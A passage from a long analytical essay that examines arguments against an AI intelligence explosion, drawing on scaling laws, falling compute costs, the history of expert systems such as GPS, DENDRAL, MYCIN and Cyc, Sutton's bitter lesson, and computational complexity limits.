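Ten times the computing multiplies the error by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the computing cuts it by 21%. Halving the error takes 2<sup>20</sup> times the computing, or about a million. A model with an error of 2 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. (This number is called the perplexity, and is e raised to the power of the error.) Ten times the computing would lower it to 5.9. Later versions of the law add a constant for the error that will always remain, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

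Thorstad points out that this law also falls far short of what an intelligence explosion would need. Improvement is less than proportional to the increase in inputs, and a shortage of any one input, such as data, can limit it. But reducing prediction error is only a means of making models more capable, and a small reduction can make a large difference to what a model can do.

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong will finish about one attempt in 23,000. If it gets 0.1% wrong, it will finish 37% of its attempts. On a test of such tasks, the model's score would stay near zero through years of steady improvement and then rise quickly. A mistake is less likely to ruin a real task, since a model can detect it and go back. Thorstad accepts that abilities sometimes appear suddenly, but replies that a few such jumps don't add up to an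 argument for an explosion. That seems right, but the jumps do mean that we can learn little from a flattening curve for prediction error about when a machine will overtake people at a particular job.

Prediction error also doesn't measure what a model learns later in training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimated how much this omission matters for models that anyone can download. Among models that had reached the same perplexity, a measure of prediction error, in their first stage of training, scores on a combined index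 of benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If other models behave the same way, the original scaling law would miss about half of recent progress.

### Computing during training and afterwards

Deep Blue did most of its computing during the game, while AlphaZero did most of it beforehand, in training. Test-time compute, the computing that a finished program spends on a particular move or question, can partly replace training.

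In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much less a game-playing program needs to search when it has had more training. Jones trained many small versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and then varied how much they searched before each move. A player with ten times as much training could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. The search can be reduced this way until the player no longer searches at all.

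A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for test-time compute with every question. Heavy training therefore suits a model that will answer billions of easy questions, while long reasoning suits a few very valuable questions.

Language models began using much more test-time compute in 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes this as a change of direction. Developers had made little further progress in scaling up the first stage of training, apart from GPT-4.5, which used ten times more computing but was soon retired by OpenAI. They turned to reinforcement learning instead, and the models became much better at hard mathematics and software engineering. Much of this gain comes from the models making good use of a longer chain of reasoning,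 which requires more computing each time they are used.

Repeated attempts also have diminishing returns. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a checker can recognise a correct answer, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance and 200 give it 87%. If the chance on each attempt is zero, no number of attempts will help, and the model is like Vinge's sped-up dog. Training can raise that chance above zero, and using more test-time compute for repeated attempts then makes a solution more likely.

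### Falling costs

One way around the problem of scales is to fix a level of performance and measure what it costs, because costs in dollars can be compared directly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, did this for five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well at 0.04 cents a question. Across all five benchmarks the cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year, with faster falls for mathematics (16- to 19-fold) and slower ones for games (7- to 10-fold).

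If each equal step in performance takes ten times the computing, a 13-fold annual fall in cost would allow slightly more than one step a year on a constant budget. This is only a rough guide, because the figure measures how quickly existing levels of performance get cheaper, not how quickly new ones arrive. Part of the fall may also reflect business decisions. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up, which would explain why costs fall 75-fold a year at first and only about fivefold two years later. A reader of their article added that investors' money lets AI companies sell below cost. Estimates of the fall also vary with the method, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

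Training a model to a given capability also takes less computing than it used to. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined about 40 benchmarks into one index, placed about 200 models on it, and compared each model's position with the computing used to train it. They found that the computing needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year. An earlier estimate, in *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), was 4.5 times. On a similar index, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Lewis's objection applies to that comparison, because a point may not represent the same amount of improvement everywhere on the index.

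Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more computing. He still describes computing as an important foundation of AI research and development. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* had called the growth of computing "the key to AI progress". McCandlish's account deserves more weight than Epoch AI's for Anthropic's models, because he has seen data that outsiders haven't, but other companies may differ.

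The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because some algorithms only show their value at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the transformer, which replaced an older type of network, the LSTM, in language models after 2017. In small experiments with about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much computing as the transformer to do equally well. With 10<sup>17</sup> operations, it needed 28 times as much. Without the growth in computing, the transformer would have looked like a modest improvement.

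Diminishing returns have not stopped progress, because computing and efficiency have both grown exponentially. Under the scaling law, if computing grows by a constant factor each year, error falls by a constant percentage each year. It is less clear how long this growth can last. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, its annual spending would exceed world economic output in about six years.

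Spending will have to slow long before then, and Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow with it, because chips no longer improve fast enough to compensate. Efficiency might account for more of the progress in language models. A sixfold annual gain in efficiency is worth more than a fourfold rise in spending and costs much less. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on the same expensive chips, so limits on computing would probably slow efficiency gains too.

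## Reasoning methods and knowledge

Geist argues that better reasoning algorithms could not make a machine superintelligent, although better algorithms have contributed much of the recent progress in AI. He bases this on the 1960s and 1970s, when many AI researchers lost faith in general reasoning methods and began to fill their programs with expert knowledge. The change followed disappointing results from the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon wrote with the programmer J. C. Shaw.

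### The General Problem Solver

GPS kept its method of solving problems separate from the facts about any particular problem. Besides the starting situation and the goal, a user had to describe the operators, which are the actions available, each with its own conditions. The user also listed the differences that could exist between two situations, and supplied a table of the operators that could reduce each difference. GPS then used three procedures:

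- To turn one situation into another, it picked the most serious difference between them and made reducing that difference a subgoal.
- To reduce a difference, it looked up a suitable operator in the table and made applying it a subgoal.
- To apply an operator, it checked the operator's conditions. If the situation didn't meet them, it treated the mismatch as a new difference and reduced that first.

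In one of the puzzles it solved, a monkey is in a room with a box, and some bananas hang out of reach. The monkey can walk, push the box, climb onto it and grab the bananas. Newell (1983) notes in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that the puzzle resembles a task the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler gave to a chimpanzee named Sultan.

The goal is to get the bananas into the monkey's hand. At the start its hand is empty, and the table lists grabbing as the operator that changes this. But grabbing works only if the box is under the bananas and the monkey is on the box. The box is in the wrong place, so GPS looks up pushing, which requires the monkey to be beside the box. The monkey is somewhere else, so GPS looks up walking, which has no unmet conditions. The monkey can now walk to the box and push it under the bananas. The last difference is that the monkey is still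 on the floor, so it climbs onto the box and grabs the bananas.

The user has given GPS a lot of help here by deciding that the position of the box matters and the colour of the walls doesn't, and by ranking the differences by difficulty. If GPS had dealt with the monkey's height before the position of the box, the monkey would have climbed onto the box in the wrong place.

Newell and Simon first used GPS to prove theorems in symbolic logic. In their 1969 book *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, George Ernst and Newell extended it to eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, simple integrals and parsing sentences. They wanted variety more than difficulty, and most of the problems were easy. Their main difficulty was representation. The program needed a format general enough to express every task but structured enough for it to find the differences and apply the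 operators, and each extension of the format made the second requirement harder to meet. In another 1969 work, Newell described "an inverse relationship between the generality of a method and its power". A specialised method can exploit conditions that a general method can't count on, because they hold only in one field.

By 1976 the program had become a joke. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, wrote that "GPS" now meant "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles" (quoted in C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*). He thought it should have been called LFGNS, for "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". That name is a fair description, since GPS searches a network of possible situations and chooses each step by the differences it can detect at that point.

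Geist quotes the joke as evidence that GPS failed, but McDermott was mainly complaining about the program's name. He objected to "wishful mnemonics", which Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains as giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that the names fit. The stronger evidence against GPS is that it solved only problems of modest difficulty. But those results come from one method on 1960s computers, so they show little about what other methods could do.

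### Rules taken from experts

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, took the opposite approach and gave a program a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. In 1965 he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began work on DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum. Bruce Buchanan soon joined them. A mass spectrometer breaks up a chemical sample with a beam of electrons and records the masses of the fragments and how much there is of each. The chemist has to infer how the atoms fitted together, which is hard because the same atoms can form many different molecules. *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), by Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, lists 11 possible structures for one formula with four carbon atoms, 1,936 for a similar one with nine, and over 14 million for another compound with twenty.

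DENDRAL's most general method generated every plausible structure, predicted its spectrum and compared the prediction with the data. This took far too long for all but the smallest molecules, so the team added a planner, which used chemists' rules to exclude most structures before the search began.

The rule for ketones shows how this worked. A ketone has a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom by a double bond, with a chain of atoms on either side. It tends to break next to this carbon–oxygen group, which has a mass of 28. The group can stay with either chain, so the masses of the two possible fragments containing it add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. The planner looked for two peaks with this sum, at least one of them high, and for a high peak 28 units below each. Butanone, for example, has a mass of 72, and its two fragments have masses of 43 and 57, which add up to 100.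 With such rules, DENDRAL generated only the correct structure out of the 11 candidates for butanone.

For the compound with twenty carbon atoms, the rules for mass spectra left almost 1.3 million candidates. A second instrument could show how many methyl groups (carbon atoms with three hydrogens each) the molecule contained, which reduced the list to one. Feigenbaum and his co-authors estimated that the specialised methods could be 30,000 times as fast as the program's most general ones. DENDRAL matched the best human experts on some families of molecules, but in most of chemistry it performed "as a novice, or worse".

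MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, applied the same strategy to medicine. It had about 500 if-then rules for identifying bacterial infections and choosing antibiotics. Its inference method was simple, and the Stanford group could reuse it by taking out the rules about infections and putting in rules about something else. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how they did this to make PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease. One of PUFF's rules, put into plainer English, was:

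IF

- the patient's airways are at least mildly obstructed,
- the lungs are at least mildly impaired in passing gas into the blood,
- total lung capacity is at least 110% of the predicted value, and
- the share of that capacity left after breathing out fully is at least 10 points above the predicted value,

THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that the patient has emphysema.

The program reasoned backwards. To find out whether a patient had emphysema, it collected the rules with that conclusion and checked their conditions. If it had not yet determined whether the airways were obstructed, it looked for rules that could settle this, and so on until it reached the measurements.

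The 0.9 is a certainty factor, a rough measure of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. In MYCIN's method, the program multiplies this factor by its certainty in the least certain condition. If that certainty is 0.8, emphysema gets a certainty of 0.72. If a second rule then supports emphysema at 0.5, the program closes half the gap between 0.72 and 1, which raises the certainty to 0.86.

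An expert on lung disease supplied PUFF's knowledge. The engineers worked through 100 cases with him and wrote down 55 rules that no medical textbook contained, testing them on more cases as they went. The expert was sometimes surprised, and sometimes frustrated, when his own rules led logically to wrong diagnoses. The work took less than 50 hours of his time and 20 person-weeks of the engineers' time. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with the expert about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the engineers required.

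In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a stricter test of MYCIN itself, a blinded evaluation in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. For each of ten difficult meningitis cases, they collected ten treatments: one each from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, and three less experienced people, plus the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated the treatments without knowing that any came from a computer.

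| Source of the treatment | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Best of the five specialists | 50 | 62.5% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Lowest-rated of the five specialists | 34 | 42.5% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

Ten cases are enough to show that a program with a very simple way of reasoning could give advice at about the level of specialists, but too few to show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, whom it beat by only two ratings. The raters also disagreed a lot with each other, since no one's treatments satisfied them even two-thirds of the time. Doctors never used MYCIN routinely, partly because they had to sit at a terminal and type answers to a long series of questions.

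### What the knowledge principle implies

Feigenbaum concluded from these programs that a program's power comes mainly from the specialist knowledge it uses, and "only very secondarily" from how general or powerful its inference method is. This became known as the knowledge principle. Programs therefore had to be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". He thought the same was true of people, since a chess master is unlikely to also be an expert in algebra.

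PUFF is good evidence for the principle, because the engineers turned a program for infections into one for lung disease by changing only its knowledge. An experiment on MYCIN also supports it: William Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded the program's certainty factors to much coarser scales, and its conclusions seldom changed. For problems like these, the details of the inference method mattered little.

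Geist's inference about superintelligence goes well beyond Feigenbaum's evidence. Feigenbaum offered the principle as a hypothesis drawn from experience, and he called the inference method secondary but didn't say it was useless. One simple method was good enough for diagnosing lung disease, but a better one might still help in mathematics or engineering.

Newell's account of the period is also less favourable to Geist. Newell agrees that many researchers in the 1970s thought knowledge had replaced search, but reports that search reappeared in the new knowledge-based programs except when their problems were very easy compared with the knowledge in them. He argues that an intelligent system needs to search both its memory for relevant knowledge and the range of possible solutions, and he considered the dispute moot by 1980. Newell warns that he was a partisan in some of this history, and as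 a co-author of GPS he had an interest in defending search. But the chess programs support his account, since by 1975 the best of them relied on examining as many as a million positions a move.

DENDRAL itself poses another problem for Geist. Before writing the planner, the team tried having the program consult its general theory of mass spectrometry whenever it extended a partial structure. This failed because it took too long and the theory was least useful at the stage when it was most needed. The planner's rules came largely from the same theory. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe the change as turning "first principles" into "cookbook recipes". Much of the 30,000-fold gain therefore came from putting knowledge into a form that the program could use early and with little computation. A machine that could reorganise its own knowledge in this way might become far more capable without learning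 any new facts about the world. The team also wrote that a program should take over deriving the recipes.

In a later statement of the principle, Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, counted methods and heuristics as part of a program's knowledge, along with facts and concepts. By this definition, a machine that finds better ways of solving problems has gained knowledge. This makes the principle easier to accept, but it no longer rules out superintelligence through better reasoning.

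### Cyc

If a program's power comes from knowledge, somebody has to supply that knowledge. Feigenbaum found that experts know more than they realise, so an engineer has to draw the rules out of them case by case. The resulting programs also contained no knowledge from outside their field, a limitation Lenat illustrated with a joke about a skin disease program that diagnosed measles when given a description of a rusty old car.

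In 1984 Lenat set out to give a computer the common sense that such programs lacked. His project, Cyc, employed people to write down in formal logic facts too obvious for encyclopedias to include, such as that people who die stay dead and that nobody can be in two places at once. Many of these statements hold only in some settings. Vampires don't exist, for instance, but in fiction Dracula is a vampire. The project therefore divided Cyc's knowledge into thousands of "microtheories", each internally consistent.

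Lenat planned to have knowledge entered by hand only until Cyc knew enough to learn mostly by reading, which he expected by the mid-1990s. People would then help only when it got stuck. In 1986 he estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. By the time he died in 2023, it had about 30 million, 120 times as many. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project estimates that it took 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million.

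Cyc did not reach the point where reading could replace its human teachers. Its company, Cycorp, found customers for it, including the Cleveland Clinic, where it helped researchers find patients who met complicated criteria. But it never came close to general human intelligence. It is hard to say how far it fell short, because Cycorp published few results on tests that were also used on other systems.

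Cyc counts against the simplest reading of the knowledge principle, since it had more hand-written knowledge than any other program and this was not enough. Its reasoning methods also mattered a great deal. General logical inference over so many statements was too slow, so the engineers wrote more than a thousand specialised inference modules, which is hard to reconcile with the remark that "almost any inference method will do". But Cyc is also evidence for Geist's position. Forty years of well-funded work did not overcome the shortage of knowledge, and if people had to enter all of a machine's knowledge by hand, superintelligence would be out of reach.

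### How language models acquire knowledge

Feigenbaum's group never thought that people would always have to enter the knowledge. Their retrospective, *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), states that the project sought generality by automating the acquisition of knowledge. *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science* (Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, 1971) had already described Meta-DENDRAL, a program that would reason from data to general rules. The program later found previously unpublished rules for the mass spectra of several families of steroids. It did the knowledge engineer's job, though only in one small area of chemistry.

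Language models do it on a vastly larger scale, as a by-product of learning to predict text. Suppose a passage reads "The capital of Australia is" and the next word is "Canberra". The error for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 10% has an error of 2.3, and one that gave it 90% has an error of 0.1. Training changes each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Grammar alone doesn't determine which city comes next, so over many such passages the parameters come to encode the fact, without anyone writing a rule for it.

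Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much a model can store in this way by training small models on invented biographies. In a 2024 paper, they reported that a model could hold about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

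Models are slow to learn rare facts, whereas a person can learn a fact from reading it once. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted how many documents in a model's training data were relevant to each question in a set. One model with 176 billion parameters correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had ten relevant documents and over 55% of those that had ten thousand.

A model may also be unable to use what it has learned. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, and it was right 79% of the time. When they named the parent and asked for the celebrity, it was right 33% of the time, although the same fact answers both questions. DENDRAL's designers had faced a similar problem when their program contained the theory it needed, but in the wrong form.

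Even so, language models passed a test of common sense that Cyc's supporters would have been glad to see it pass. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a program is given a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and must say what "it" refers to. The answer depends on knowing how trophies and suitcases behave. By 2019 a language model could answer about 90% of the questions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), co-written by Ernest Davis, who helped to develop the challenge, accepts the result but denies that it shows the models have human-like common sense. The paper may be right about that, but for the question of the bottleneck, it matters more that the models obtained the relevant knowledge without anyone writing it out in logic.

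In medicine the change since MYCIN is just as large. In 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested a system built on OpenAI's o3 on 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order, and it diagnosed up to 85.5% of cases correctly, while practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors could not look anything up or consult a colleague, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. But MYCIN needed years of interviews to cover a few kinds of infection, whereas the new system covered much of medicine using a model with no special training in diagnosis.

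The knowledge principle therefore identified a real bottleneck in the AI of the 1970s, but it did not show that the bottleneck was permanent. The principle is about how inference methods compare when knowledge is held fixed, whereas a better learning method gets more knowledge out of the same data. A machine that improved its own way of learning could become more capable by knowing more, as Feigenbaum's principle would predict.

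Some of the old bottleneck remains. Text contains only what people have written down, and no textbook had PUFF's rules. Developers now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write examples for their models and grade the models' answers, which is still knowledge engineering. Neither text nor interviews can provide knowledge that nobody has yet.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton reads the history of AI almost the opposite way from Geist. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. In his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and by a large margin.

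Sutton described a pattern he saw in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computing keeps getting cheaper, and eventually someone overtakes them with a simpler program that uses much more computing. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could make use of unlimited computing. In chess, Deep Blue won by searching on a huge scale, which dismayed researchers who had tried to make programs understand the game as people do. The lesson is bitter because the winning method uses so little of what the researchers knew.

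Sutton and Feigenbaum agree more than this suggests. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays well because it contains a great deal of knowledge about chess. Sutton argues that people should not be the ones to put such knowledge in. He wanted programs that make discoveries as we do, rather than ones that contain what we have already discovered. DENDRAL's success doesn't contradict him, since he grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short run, and in 1970 no computer could have learned the rules of mass spectrometry from raw data on the scale needed.

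The lesson has weaknesses as a historical law. Sutton's examples come from fields where data is plentiful or where a program can play millions of games against itself. The claim is also hedged with "ultimately", with no deadline, so a field where expert knowledge still works better can't refute it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had only moved to another part of the work. Convolutional networks had transformed computer vision, but their designers had built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. People had also chosen the networks' structure and labelled the training images. Brooks added that learning by brute force needs far more examples than a child does, uses a lot of energy, and depends on chip improvements that were already slowing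 down. He thought researchers should consider "the total cost of any solution", including the human effort.

A year later, an experiment at Google tested his main example. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to recognise images. It had very little built-in knowledge of how images work. After training on 1.3 million images, it did a few percentage points worse than comparable convolutional networks. After training on 300 million, it matched or beat the best of them and took less computing to train. The convolutional networks' built-in assumptions about images were an advantage only when data was scarce. Sutton would have predicted this, although people still had to invent the transformer and collect 300 million labelled images.

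Sutton was not sure that language models were the best confirmation yet of the bitter lesson, though many people took them to be. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use enormous amounts of computing but also depend on enormous amounts of human knowledge, in the form of text. He argued that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that because they have no goal beyond predicting the next word, they get no feedback from the world on whether they were right. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models one more example of researchers relying too heavily on what people already know.

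Patel suggested that imitating people might be a good starting point for learning from experience, and developers have partly taken this approach. After the first stage of training, models now go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a checker marks the answer, and training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. For mathematics and programming, this supplies the goal and the right answer that Sutton said were missing. His objection applies more strongly to work whose results nobody can quickly check, such as running a company or planning a long research project.

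However, Sutton's doubts about language models don't support Geist's inference. Sutton expects a better general method of learning to replace these models, while the inference implies that a machine could not gain that much from a better method.

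## Problems that outgrow any computer

Geist argues that a machine with all the knowledge it needs may still lack the time to use it, because of the combinatorial explosion. As a problem gets larger, the number of possible combinations grows so fast that no computer can try them all.

Suppose a robot has ten choices at each step of a plan. It has 10 plans of one step to consider, 100 of two steps and 10<sup>n</sup> of n steps. A computer that can check 10<sup>13</sup> plans in an hour can look 13 steps ahead in that time. A computer ten million times as fast, which is the ratio Bostrom gave between the speeds of processors and neurons, can check 10<sup>20</sup> plans in an hour and look 20 steps ahead, only seven more than the slower one.

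How much a faster computer helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a computer can solve problems up to size 20 in an hour. The table shows the largest problem that a machine ten million times as fast could solve in the same time.

| Work for a problem of size n | Largest size on the faster machine |
| --- | --- |
| n² | 63,245 |
| n³ | 4,308 |
| 2<sup>n</sup> | 43 |
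| 10<sup>n</sup> | 27 |
| n! (the number of orders in which a van could visit n addresses) | 25 |

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the work of solving it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. The other three rows are typical of intractable problems.

Walsh points out that even exponential improvement in hardware makes little difference to some problems. If computers double in speed every year, the largest solvable problem in the 2<sup>n</sup> row grows by one item a year, and in the n! row by less than one. Other problems are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing found the best-known example in 1936, when he proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

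### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, to assess AI research. In his 1973 report, he blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion. Researchers had written programs that worked with a handful of objects and facts, and had expected them to handle more as computers improved. But the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of facts. Going from 20 facts to 2,000 raises the number of possible groups of three from 1,140 to more than 1.3 billion.

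Lighthill saw this as an obstacle to any general-purpose program with a large store of knowledge. He thought programs did well only where people had built in detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but a few universities.

Lighthill was right about the programs of the time, but he had no proof that better methods would fail. His argument applies only to programs that have to search through most of the combinations. Deep Blue faced a combinatorial explosion in every game and still beat Kasparov, 24 years after Lighthill's report.

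The theory that might have supplied one was only two years old. In 1971 Stephen Cook had identified the first of the NP-complete problems, a large family whose solutions are easy to check but seem very hard to find. A fast general method for any one of them would give a fast method for all, but most theorists believe no such method exists.

### One construct too many

In 1984 Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque applied this theory to the formal languages in which AI programs stored facts. They started with a small language for describing classes of things. Users could combine descriptions ("a person who is also a doctor"), say that someone has at least one of something ("has a child"), and say that all the ones they have fit a description ("whose children are all doctors").

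Programs that use such a language often have to work out whether one description implies another. For example, a man whose children are all rich doctors is also a man whose children are all doctors. In the small language a program can check this quickly, because it only has to match each part of the second description to a part of the first. The time it needs grows no faster than the square of the length of the descriptions.

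Brachman and Levesque then added a construct that narrows a relation, as in "friends who have children". Suppose a program knows two facts about Anna:

- All her friends who have children are doctors.
- All her friends whose children are all rich are doctors.

All Anna's friends are doctors, but it takes both facts to show this. A friend with children is a doctor because of the first fact. A friend without children has no child who isn't rich, which logicians count as having only rich children, so the second fact applies. The program has to consider these two cases separately, because it can't find the answer by matching parts of descriptions.

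A harder question might also depend on whether each friend has pets, cars or brothers. Each distinction doubles the number of cases, so ten distinctions give 1,024 cases and fifty give more than 10<sup>15</sup>. A well-designed program can often skip most of them. But Brachman and Levesque proved that no method can answer every such question quickly unless the NP-complete problems can also be solved quickly.

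They concluded that designers face a trade-off between how much a language can express and how quickly a program can reason with it. Peter Norvig drew the general lesson in his 1992 textbook, *Paradigms of Artificial Intelligence Programming*. Geist quotes the book to support his premise about very simple languages.

Levesque and Brachman recommended languages without the constructs that are slow to reason with. In 1991 Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil objected that such languages were too weak to be generally useful. They also rejected worst-case time as the measure of a knowledge system, and thought designers should weigh the usefulness of the answers against the resources needed to produce them and the harm from an occasional failure to answer.

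Later practice partly supports both sides. SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary of about 300,000 concepts, uses a language that omits "all" but keeps "some". In 2011 Yevgeny Kazakov and colleagues presented ELK, a program that could work out the whole hierarchy of SNOMED CT's concepts in seconds. The restriction made this speed possible, and the language could still express a large part of medicine. Cyc's engineers kept a much more expressive language and as a result needed their thousand special-purpose inference modules.

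Geist thought neural networks would face the same trade-off, but language models have mostly avoided it. To produce a token, a standard model does about two arithmetic operations for each of its parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times the computing, however many facts the parameters hold. They give up some reliability, though. Brachman and Levesque's theorem applies to programs that must answer every query correctly, and language models sometimes answer wrongly. A model also can't check a million separate cases while producing a single token. It has to reason through them at length, use another program, or guess.

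### Worst cases and typical cases

An exponential worst case means only that some problems of each size are very hard. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply to arguments like Geist's, Gwern collects examples of intractable problems that people solve all the time. One is satisfiability, the problem Cook studied. A program receives a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A or B or not C", and must find values that meet all the conditions or show that none exist. Engineers use satisfiability solvers to check chip designs and software and to make plans.

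With n true-or-false variables there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible sets of values, but modern solvers rule out most of them in bulk. Suppose a solver first sets A to true. The conditions then force B to be true and C to be false, but another condition forbids that combination. The solver infers that A must be false, adds this to its list of conditions, and never sets A to true again. If the problem has 100 variables, this step eliminates 2<sup>99</sup> possibilities.

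Gwern quotes results that Jussi Rintanen published in 2012 for problems of this kind drawn from planning. In one problem, about satellites, the solver handled 19.9 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds. The number of possible combinations of values has about six million digits. However, the problem must have been easy for its size, because the solver never had to undo a guess.

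The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places, has a similar record. In 2006 a team led by David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, and the computation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Finding a nearly perfect tour takes much less computation. By 2007, according to Gwern, researchers had a tour of 1.9 million towns and cities around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

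Practical problems are often easier than the worst case because they have structure. Towns lie on a map, for instance, so a good tour rarely goes from one end of a continent to the other and back. People can also change the problem. A company whose robots can't find their way around an arbitrary building can paint lines on its warehouse floor for them to follow.

Some small problems still defeat these solvers. One is whether 21 pigeons can fit into 20 holes with one pigeon in each, written as conditions on 420 true-or-false variables. The answer is obviously no, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the step-by-step logic standard solvers rely on needs a proof whose length grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A program that can count gets the answer at once. This example is awkward for Geist's claim that refining the inference method gains a machine little, because here the method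 determines whether the machine answers instantly or not at all.

Worst-case theorems are therefore poor evidence about what a machine could do in practice. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, argues that complexity theory implies nothing practical about the limits of AI or of people. That is too strong, since cryptography depends on problems that are hard in typical cases as well. A sceptical essay on the website of Pebblebed, an American investment firm, points out that code-makers choose problems an attacker can't solve without the key, and that few serious people expect strong AI to make cryptography useless. The essay adds that hard problems are common enough outside cryptography to limit AI as they limit us.

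Even a hard problem gives limited protection if an attacker can avoid solving it. Gwern notes that America's National Security Agency has read encrypted messages by intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and exploiting faulty software, without solving the mathematical problem behind the encryption.

### Heuristics and the human level

Walsh accepts that much of AI consists of heuristics that work well on problems with intractable worst cases, but argues that these heuristics have limits. For some classes of problem, even a superhuman intelligence could not find good approximate answers.

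Johan Håstad proved a result of this kind in 1997 for satisfiability problems in which every condition involves three variables, like the one above. Each condition fails for only one of the eight ways to set its variables, so setting every variable by tossing a coin meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Håstad showed that, unless the NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no fast method, however clever, can guarantee a noticeably larger share in every case. This remains true even for problems where it is possible to meet all the conditions.

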